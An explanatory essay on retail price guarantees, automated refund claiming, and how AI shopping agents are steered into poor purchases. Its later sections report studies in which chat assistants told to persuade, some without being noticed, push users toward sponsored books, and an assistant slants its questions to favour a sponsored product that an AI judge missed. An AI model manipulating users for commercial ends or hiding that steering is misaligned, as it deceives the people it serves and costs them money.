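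A guest can also be left waiting for a reply as the free cancellation deadline approaches. In a letter to Hilton, Cooperstock (2022) describes finding a room on Hotels.com for $151.76 that was like the one he had already booked. He reserved it as well and submitted a claim. He had no reply by the afternoon of the last day for free cancellation, so he spent about half an hour on the phone. This is one guest's account, but Hilton's current terms don't guarantee a response time. The Hong Kong Consumer Council has called claims under hotel price guarantees a "daunting task" because every detail of the two bookings must match.

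### Software that claimed refunds automatically

Ten years ago, two American companies, Paribus and Earny, built software that read a customer's purchase records, checked for price drops and requested refunds. Earny kept 25% of what it recovered, according to Consumer Reports' *Credit card benefits being rolled back*. Paribus had more than 700,000 users 16 months after its launch, when the bank Capital One bought it (FinTech Futures' *Capital One buys online price tracker Paribus*).

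Amazon was the first big test of how shops would respond. It used to refund the difference on request if its price fell within seven days of a purchase. Doctor of Credit's *Amazon Ends It’s Price Protection Policy* points out that these refunds had cost Amazon little because most buyers never asked for them. In May 2016, the month Earny launched, news sites reported that Amazon had limited the refunds to televisions. Earny's co-founder told Good e-Reader that about half of Earny's requests had been for Amazon purchases.

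The timing suggests that Amazon stopped the refunds because of automated claims, but it told reporters that its policy hadn't changed, according to CBS News. HotHardware's *Amazon Nixes Courtesy Post-Sale Price Match Refunds, Says It’s Protecting Customer Security* reports that Amazon cited customers' security. That concern was reasonable, since the services filing the claims asked for people's login details.

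Card companies withdrew price protection soon afterwards and gave a different reason. In 2018, Discover blamed "prolonged low usage", and Chase said it sometimes had to retire "lesser used benefits". *Citi to remove travel, shopping benefits from rewards cards* (2019) reports that Citi ended its Price Rewind scheme in September 2019, citing "sustained low usage". Matt Schulz, an analyst at CreditCards.com, told Consumer Reports that issuers may also drop benefits that become too popular and too costly. The magazine gives price protection as an example, because apps like Earny had taken over the paperwork that used to deter claims.

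Both explanations could be true. If 1% of cardholders connect an app that claims on everything they buy, usage is low but the cost per user is high. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more without the issuers' claim figures. But Citi also dropped roadside assistance and medical evacuation, and Chase cut lost-luggage cover. Earny didn't claim for any of those, which suggests the banks were cutting costs generally.

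The automated services didn't last either. Capital One ended its successor to Paribus in January 2023, according to FinanceBuzz, and a customer complained to the Better Business Bureau that Earny's login page had been broken for almost a year. Erdun (2026) argues in *What happened to Paribus, and why we built ClaimIt from scratch* that maintaining separate software for each shop's claim form cost too much, and that AI agents can now do it far more cheaply. Erdun co-founded a company that sells such an agent, and so has an interest in this being true.

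### What if filing a claim cost nothing?

An agent that buys things could easily file the claims too. Shops would then lose the protection of customers who don't bother.

Suppose a shop pays $60 for a coffee grinder, sells it for $100 and promises price adjustments. It has sold 1,000 grinders that are still within the refund window, and is considering a one-week sale at $85. It would make a profit of $16,000 that week by selling 400 grinders at $100, or $20,000 by selling 800 at $85, so the sale would add $4,000 before refunds.

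| Earlier buyers who claim $15 | Refunds | Effect of the sale on profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $750 | +$3,250 |
| 27% | $4,050 | −$50 |
| 60% | $9,000 | −$5,000 |

If more than about a quarter of buyers claim, the shop does better by cancelling the sale. It could also end the promise, shorten the window or make claiming harder. Cancelling the sale would be the worst result for shoppers, because everyone would keep paying $100 and there would be no price drop for an agent to find.

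Hilton's guarantee looks especially easy to exploit. If a $300 room costs $297 elsewhere, the 1% difference is just enough to qualify, and Hilton matches the lower price and takes off another 25%, which brings it to $222.75. An agent could search for such gaps after every booking. Hilton's terms already allow it to refuse claims "designed to manipulate the program", such as repeated claims based on prices that aren't public.

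Schemes with firm limits are more likely to survive. Capital One's card benefit pays at most $1,000 per account a year, however many price drops an agent finds. The bank owned Paribus and knows what automated claims cost, yet it still offers the benefit on this card. By contrast, Hotels.com's British site excludes bookings made since 16 September 2024 from its *Price Guarantee*.

### Do price guarantees keep prices high?

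Economists disagree about whether shoppers should want these guarantees. Some worry that promises to match rivals' prices keep prices high. Suppose two shops both sell a kettle for $80. If one cut its price to $76, it would normally win customers from the other. But if the other automatically matches the cut, its customers stay, and the first shop earns $4 less on each kettle without gaining customers, so neither shop has a reason to cut its price.

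Hviid and Shaffer showed in *Hassle costs* (1999) that this argument depends on the matching being automatic. If customers have to ask for the refund, even a little effort makes it slightly better to buy from the cheaper shop, so a shop that cuts its price still wins customers. In their model, the guarantee can't raise prices when the shops are otherwise alike, however small the effort. When the shops differ, prices can rise somewhat, but not to the level that would maximize the shops' joint profits.

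If they are right, agents that claim automatically could do harm even if no schemes close, because they would remove the effort that keeps competition going. Other models give different results, depending on their assumptions about how shops set prices. *Price-Matching Guarantees of Price Leaders* (Trost, 2016) finds that if one shop sets its price first and the other follows, a guarantee can keep prices high even when claiming takes some effort. A recent preprint, *Price–matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms*, includes a model with the opposite result, where high prices last only if claiming is troublesome enough.

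The best evidence of harm comes from German petrol stations. On 27 May 2015, Shell introduced a matching guarantee for holders of its customer card, and attempts to raise prices by 3 cents at noon followed in the next few weeks. Cabral, Dürr and colleagues argue in *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* (2021) that the guarantee helped competitors coordinate. The differences they found between areas with more and fewer Shell stations fitted their theory and were large enough to matter. But petrol is nearly identical everywhere and German stations report every price change publicly, so matching is much easier for German petrol than for headphones.

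In the 2010s, however, British supermarkets gave matching discounts automatically, the form of price matching that should worry economists most, and their profits fell. Cheaper rivals were expanding at the same time, so this is weak evidence that matching lowered prices, but it suggests that automatic matching doesn't always protect a shop's profits.

Price adjustments raise a similar concern, because a shop that must refund past customers has less reason to hold a sale, as the coffee grinder example shows. *Matching Own Prices, Rivals' Prices, or Both* (Hviid and Shaffer, 2008) finds that price matching and price adjustment promises reinforce each other when a shop makes both, as Best Buy does.

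### Cancelling and buying again

A user who can still cancel or return the purchase often doesn't need these schemes. They can buy the item again at the lower price and cancel or return the first one for a refund. No company has to agree that the two offers match, and the method works for members' prices, coupons, marketplace sellers and personal offers, as long as this user can buy at that price.

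Whether the user can cancel and buy again at a lower price depends on what the agent bought. Refundable hotel rooms usually leave the most time, and many US air tickets can be replaced within 24 hours. Cancelling a flight ends Google's price guarantee on it, so the new ticket is covered only if it has its own guarantee badge. EcomCrew reports that Amazon's auto-buy function gives users 24 hours to cancel before the item ships. If the agent bought something for $84 and the price is $72 the next morning, the user can cancel and order again.

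If the goods have already arrived, the user can still recover the price difference by buying the item again at the lower price and returning the original for free, though this takes longer. They should buy the cheaper one first, in case it sells out, and leave the original unopened. Some credit cards extend the time for returns. Chase's *Credit cards with return protection* describes a card that pays up to $500 for an eligible item within 90 days if the shop won't take it back.

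For now, agents make returns less predictable. According to Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026), there was still no agreement in June on how to handle refunds and returns for agents' purchases. Before letting an agent buy anything expensive, a user should check that the order will appear in their own shop account, where they can cancel it themselves.

### Is it worth the effort?

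For a claim, the expected gain is

chance of success × refund − value of the time it takes

Filing a card claim by hand typically takes about 45 minutes, according to Startup Guide's *Earny* (2024), a profile of the company that sold an alternative to filing by hand. Suppose the $129 headphones now cost $109, the user values their time at $20 an hour, and a claim has a 60% chance of success. The other times and chances in this table are also invented.

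| What the user does | Time | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files a claim by hand | 45 minutes | 0.6 × $20 − $15 | −$3.00 |
| Uses a service that keeps 25% of the refund | None | 0.6 × $15 | $9.00 |
| Has an agent file the claim and checks it | 3 minutes | 0.6 × $20 − $1 | $11.00 |
| Cancels before shipping and buys again, with a 95% chance that the low price lasts | 6 minutes | 0.95 × $20 − $2 | $17.00 |
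| Buys again and returns the first pair, with a 5% chance that the shop refuses it | 30 minutes | 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $109 − $10 | $3.55 |

Filing the claim by hand is worthwhile only for a refund above $25. Returning the headphones gains much less than cancelling the order, mainly because a return takes time and carries a small risk of having to keep a second pair. A user who lets an agent shop should therefore check the price while the order can still be cancelled, even if the return period lasts weeks.

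## Which bad purchases pass a price check?

A price check can't show that a different product, seller or contract would have served the user better. Price guarantees have the same limit, since they pay only when someone sells the identical item for less. In several recent experiments, shopping agents mostly went wrong by paying the going price for something the user shouldn't have bought.

### What the check takes as given

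Each purchase in the middle column of this invented table could pass a price check.

| What the check ignores | Purchase that passes | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A $60 blender that breaks after a year | A $65 blender that lasts five years |
| Fit to the request | A $700 television that blurs fast movement, for a user who plays video games | A $700 television that doesn't |
| Terms | Antivirus software at $30 that renews at $90 a year | Similar software at $45 every year |
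| Seller | A $39 charger from a seller who often fails to deliver | The same charger for $40 from a reliable seller |

The blender with the lower price costs $60 per year of use, and the other costs $13. The antivirus software that starts at $30 costs $210 over three years, while the competing product costs $135.

With the charger, the check actually favors the wrong purchase. Suppose 10% of orders from the $39 seller end in a total loss with no refund, compared with 2% of orders from the $40 seller. Then

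expected cost = price + chance of a total loss × price

The $39 charger costs $39 + 0.10 × $39 = $42.90 on average, and the $40 one costs $40 + 0.02 × $40 = $40.80. An agent that chooses the $40 charger saves its user $2.10 on average, but a user comparing the two prices would think it had wasted a dollar. The $39 offer is better only if its chance of a loss is below about 4.6%.

Return terms can reverse the result. If both sellers refund failed orders in full and the user loses only $6 in return postage, the chargers cost $39.60 and $40.12, so the cheaper offer is the better buy.

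An agent has to estimate these chances from ratings and warranties, since it can't inspect the goods. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market where buyer agents see only the advertised quality and the price, and discover the true quality after paying. Sellers can lie about quality but can't set their own prices, so a buyer can't spot a dishonest seller by an unusual price. In one version, buyers have instructions to consider whether a product has a warranty, because the seller then has something at risk.

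The terms may also be hard to establish later. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a test of how well merchants' websites serve agents, describes an agent that read everything a page showed about a stay and still couldn't tell whether the stay fitted the budget. The agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms the page showed when it had to decide. If a shop changes its returns policy a week after a purchase, a user without a record can't show which terms the agent accepted.

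### What a seller can do with one sentence

Sellers write their own product descriptions, and a single sentence in one can be worth a lot of money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this value in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They gave AI models pairs of headphones or coffee machines matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sales phrase to one product's description. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. They used the price increase at that point as the value of the phrase. They also swapped the order of the products and switched which one carried the phrase, so neither could explain the result.

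The main experiment covered seven models and 113,472 choices. A separate test covered Jev, a 2026 model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of writing text. These are the headphone results for two of the seven models and for Jev.

| Phrase added to the description | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0.3% |
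| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.4% |

When the prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the stock warning 95% of the time and the product with either best-seller claim at least as often. Counting only wins would have made these phrases look about equally powerful. But the monetary value of the phrases and control sentences that won at least 95% of the time ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price.

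GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since, so these percentages probably don't describe the agents people use now. The differences between models also need careful interpretation, because Claude Sonnet too chose the product with the experts' recommendation most of the time when prices were equal. It reacts so strongly to price that a small increase outweighs even an effective phrase.

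Paying more for a best-seller is not necessarily a mistake, because a product that 100,000 people chose may well be better. To test the effect of wording alone, the researchers described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with the equivalent "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for the first.

Sellers can also have an AI model rewrite their product descriptions to appeal to buyer agents. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave a model a product's description and its competitors' market shares, and asked it to make the description more attractive without inventing features. The new text made no significant difference in three quarters of the cases, but the gains in the rest were often large. For example, one phone cover's share of purchases by Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 23.6 percentage points.

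A price check would miss all of this. On a $130 pair of headphones, 12.9% is about $17. If an agent buys the best-seller for $145 instead of a nearly identical pair for $130, and every shop charges $145 for the best-seller, the remainder is zero. The user would have to look up the other pair to find the extra $15.

### What a shop can do with its layout

The shop decides which products appear first and which carry a badge. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, with listings adapted from Amazon. They randomly shuffled the positions and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and they also varied prices and ratings. Then they told three models from 2025 to buy something suitable for a typical person.

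All three models favored the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. The "Overall Pick" badge also raised a product's chance of selection, from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

The researchers also worked out how much the badge was worth in money. In their statistical model, a product's appeal to Claude Sonnet 4 falls by 1.623 for each unit of the logarithm of its price, and the badge adds 1.060. The two effects cancel when

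price with badge ÷ price without badge = e^(1.060 ÷ 1.623) ≈ 1.92

By this estimate, an office lamp with the badge is as attractive to the agent at $96 as the same lamp without it at $50. The experiment probably didn't test price changes that large, so the 92% depends on the formula holding beyond the tested range. Still, if an agent follows badges this closely, the shop has a lot of power over what the agent buys.

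The "Sponsored" label by itself slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen. That doesn't protect the user much, because sellers who pay for an advert usually get a better position along with the label.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested the combination. They built nine imitation marketplaces for goods and services such as groceries, sneakers and short stays. Each task asked an agent to find the one product in the catalogue that met certain requirements and was best on certain preferences, such as the lightest laptop under $1,000. The agent shopped once in a neutral version of the site and once in a version that promoted six wrong products, picked at random, with top positions, badges, discount labels and stock warnings. Prices and product facts were identical in both versions.

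| Result across five model families | Neutral shop | Steering shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent bought the right product | 78.6% | 17.3% |
| Agent bought one of the six promoted products | 1.3% | 62.8% |

The researchers also tested GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, at a low reasoning setting, switching on one method at a time. The model had made no mistakes on these tasks in the neutral shop.

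| Method in use | Right product bought |
|---|---|
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| Ranking that favors certain products | 75.0% |
| Fees or options priced late | 83.3% |
| Preselected extras and bundles | 90.0% |
| Discount labels and reference prices | 93.3% |
| Extra steps to reach other products | 95.0% |
| Trust badges | 96.7% |
| Stock and popularity warnings | 98.3% |
| All eight together | 51.7% |

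Badges influenced the agents far less here than in the earlier mock shop. One likely reason is that CAVEAT's agents had a list of criteria, while Allouah's had no requirements to follow, so for them a badge was one of the few clues to what a typical person would like. Another may be that GPT-5.6-Sol is a much newer model. A detailed request may therefore protect fairly well against badges, but it protects less against the order of the results.

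In another test, the researchers moved an inferior product from its usual place to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it every time and bought it 48 times. They had the same facts but gave the product more weight because of where it appeared.

Larger catalogues made this worse. With 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning found the right product in 90% of attempts in the neutral shop and in none of 50 attempts in the steering shop. In all 50, it stopped on page one and chose an acceptable product.

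CAVEAT is a stress test in which the promoted products were always wrong. Real shops sometimes promote what the user wants, so CAVEAT's figures don't measure how often agents fail there. Agents are also improving. On the general-retail tasks at low reasoning, GPT-5 never found the right product in the steering shop, GPT-5.5 found it 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol found it 51.7% of the time. At high reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol found it 90% of the time.

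Because prices were the same in both versions of the shop, a price check on the product the agent bought would give the same result with or without the steering. Fees added late in the purchase are a partial exception, because the user can see on the receipt that the total was higher than the price first displayed, but can't see that another product would have been cheaper overall.

### How Amazon picks the featured offer

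Amazon makes a similar choice, between sellers of one product, when it picks the featured offer. It tells sellers that delivery and their record with customers count as well as price, but it doesn't publish the weights.

Choosing the featured offer on more than price can benefit the user. In the charger example, a rule that included reliability would feature the $40 seller, and a user who then saw the $39 offer further down the page would wrongly blame the agent.

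The same rule can also benefit Amazon. The European Commission investigated and reached the preliminary view that the criteria unduly favored Amazon's own retail business and sellers that pay for its warehousing and delivery. Amazon settled the case in December 2022, promising to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer in Europe and to show a second offer if one differs enough in price or delivery. The settlement did not establish how often the old criteria had cost buyers money.

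A price check can help here because the product is the same. If the agent buys the featured offer for $46 when another seller on the page charges $40 with the same delivery time, returns and reliability, it has overpaid by $6. If the terms differ, the user first has to decide how much the difference is worth, and Amazon's seller ratings are often the only evidence available.

### When the assistant does the selling

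A company that runs an assistant can influence a purchase more than a shop can through its layout, because the company controls what the assistant tells the user. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with one of five AI models.

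| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column gives an average accuracy score, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The middle column would be 20% by chance, so the search page barely influenced anyone, and the chat had little influence until the researchers told it to persuade. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. The models' most effective methods were adding caveats about the other books and describing those books briefly and flatly.

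It is less clear whether the participants lost anything. Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chat had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After they learned about the sponsorship, about 5 percentage points fewer of them kept it. A company that promoted its most profitable products instead of random ones could do more harm, but this experiment didn't test that.

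A price check would find nothing wrong with these choices. The books cost between $2.99 and $10, and sponsorship changed none of the prices.

An assistant can also steer a user by choosing which questions to ask. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, describes two pairs of headphones, one at $103 and one at $114. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The user truthfully answers comfort, and a separate program recommends the more comfortable pair, which is the $114 one. But the user cares most about a third feature, which the assistant never asked about and on which the $103 pair is much better.

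Li ran 40 such cases with simulated users. With neutral questions, the program chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the assistant that the platform would benefit from a sale did not change that share. It rose to 70% only when the assistant was instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. This was a very small test with invented preferences, but it suggests that many checks would miss slanted questions. An AI judge reviewed 20 recommendations based on such questions and found all of them consistent with the user's answers, even though five were clearly worse for the user. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the questions the assistant asked with how the products differed.

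### Biases that nobody paid for

An agent can make a bad purchase without any influence from a seller, shop or sponsor. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents treat their own users differently by wealth. They invented 32 users, half rich and half poor, matched on health, job, neighbourhood and recent life events. Each agent could look up its user's profile or read their emails before recommending five options from a fixed list, such as 200 flights from Denver to Chicago priced from $91 to $883.

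Most of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the richer users, although nobody had told them to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for health insurance. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers blocked access to financial information. Blocking other details, such as the user's job, usually left the gap in place or widened it.

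The agent may well be right that a rich traveller wants a direct flight in a better cabin, but not when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the worst result comes from one fairly old model. Even a perfect agent would average above $91, because the averages cover five recommendations, but it would recommend the same five flights to both users.

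The result resembles personalized pricing, but every flight cost the same for everyone, and the agent picked different flights for different users. If it books a $601 business-class seat for a user who wanted the $91 fare, a price check will show that the seat cost $601 everywhere. To find the problem, the user has to compare the ticket with the request.

A spending limit in dollars works much better than the word "cheapest". When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that the models interpret "cheapest" relative to what they think the user can afford, and that they can't interpret a dollar limit that way.

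The order in which a user lists preferences can also affect what an agent buys. The CAVEAT researchers asked GPT-5.6-Sol for products that were best on two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, without ranking them. When one preference came first, the agent bought the best product it had seen on that preference in 45 of 50 attempts. When the researchers swapped the order, it bought the best on the other preference in 41 of 50. A user who mentions weight first could therefore get a light laptop with a poor battery, and a price check would not catch the problem if the price was fair.

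A price check does catch one of these biases. When Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight identical products on the same terms, one of them slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. A user who looked at the page would see the overpayment. A price check wouldn't catch the mistakes in a similar test, where the prices were the same but one product was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4.1 failed to choose that product about 15% of the time.

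It isn't always clear whether the agent or the shop is to blame for a bad purchase. The preference for the top row is the agent's own bias, and it does the user no harm if a good product is there. If the shop sells that position, it is using the bias to influence the purchase. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, and the preference remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. An update can also change the bias. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row and the final version favored the top one, so test results for one version of an agent may not apply to the next.

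### Adjusting the price for quality

A user can extend a price check to other products by estimating what a product with certain features usually costs. Economists call this estimate a hedonic price. They collect the prices and features of many products and calculate how much each feature adds to the price. Statistical agencies use the method to work out how much of a price change in goods such as computers comes from changes in quality.

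Suppose the data for wireless headphones give

usual price = $35 + $40 for noise cancelling + $1 per hour of battery life

An agent pays $129 for noise-cancelling headphones with a 30-hour battery. A formula that estimates the usual price from those features gives $105, which leaves $24 unexplained. If every shop charged $129 for the same model, an ordinary price check that compares shops would not have revealed this difference.

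The $24 is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove an overpayment, because the headphones may be more comfortable or sound better, and the formula includes neither. The method also uses the seller's specifications without checking them, so a seller who exaggerates the battery life by 20 hours makes the headphones seem worth $20 more.

The formula measures what buyers pay for a feature, whether or not the feature is useful. If enough agents pay 20% more for products with a best-seller badge, the badge will look valuable in the data. A checker who included it in the formula would then treat the extra 20% as justified and miss the steering that the check should reveal. It's safer to use only features that someone could verify with the product in hand, and to leave out badges, sales phrases and listing position.

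### Comparing close substitutes

For a single purchase, it's usually easier to compare the product with a few others that meet the same request. The user lists the requirements, finds the cheapest products that meet all of them, and asks why the agent didn't buy one. This would expose the $601 flight, the $145 best-seller, and many purchases in CAVEAT's steering shops.

The requirements have to come from the original request, because an agent that supplies them afterwards can make them fit whatever it bought. CAVEAT introduces a tool that makes an agent record the user's requirements and preferences before it starts to browse. A second part of the tool lets the agent check, before it pays, whether it has searched enough and whether any missing fact could change the choice.

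| Version of GPT-5.6-Sol in the large steering shop | Right product bought |
|---|---|
| No help | 0% |
| Instructions to search widely and check before buying | 13.3% |
| Recorded requirements only | 6.7% |
| Check before buying only | 66.7% |
| Recorded requirements and check | 80.0% |

The agent needed more than twice as many steps with the full tool, which would make each purchase slower and more expensive to run. The tool also barely helped a smaller model, which reached only 4.2% on similar tasks. But even when the recorded requirements don't improve the agent's choice much, the user can still check the choice against them.

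Comparing substitutes can fail in the same way as the agent's search. A user who looks only at the first page of results will see the products that the shop wants to sell, so sorting by price or using another shop is better. If the agent finds the alternatives itself, it may repeat the bias in its original search.

The method also depends on the user being able to state what they want. Every task in CAVEAT has one right answer by design, whereas most real requests involve trade-offs. A particular novel has no close substitute, and a request for "a nice lamp" gives the agent almost nothing that a check could use.

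### Recording what happened after the purchase

Some faults appear only after delivery, so an agent's maker could record which orders arrived, which products broke and which the user returned. Measured figures could then replace the guesses of 10% and 2% in the charger example.

One household can't collect enough data to do this. After ten orders from the seller with a 10% failure rate, there is a 35% chance that nothing has gone wrong (0.9¹⁰). Someone would need around 135 orders from each seller to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart by the usual statistical standard. A company that runs many users' agents could reach that number for popular sellers, but not for small or new ones. A seller could also earn a good record with cheap items and then ship defective expensive ones.

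Return rates are a rough measure of quality, too. People send back good shoes that don't fit, and they keep bad $8 cables because returning them isn't worth the trouble. A difficult returns process also reduces the number of returns. The maker could ask users whether the product did what they wanted, but users can judge only what they notice. If an assistant persuades someone to buy a sponsored book, they may be happy with it and never learn about the one they would have preferred.

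The hardest cases are goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them, which economists call credence goods. A person who takes a vitamin supplement for a year usually can't tell whether it contained the stated dose. A smoke alarm that would fail in a fire looks the same as one that would work. Almost nobody returns either product, so a bad one can have excellent ratings and an almost perfect return record. A hedonic price doesn't help, because it relies on the dose the seller states. Comparing the price with that of the cheapest substitute doesn't help either, because the substitute may be cheap because it contains less.

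For goods like these, the user needs evidence from someone who has tested them, such as a laboratory or consumer group, and the agent should save it with the receipt. Insurance is even harder to judge because a laboratory can't test it. If an agent chooses a plan that costs $284 a month more because it thinks its user is rich, the extra cover may be worth the money or nearly useless. The user can compare deductibles and hospital lists, but may not learn how the insurer treats a large claim until they are seriously ill.
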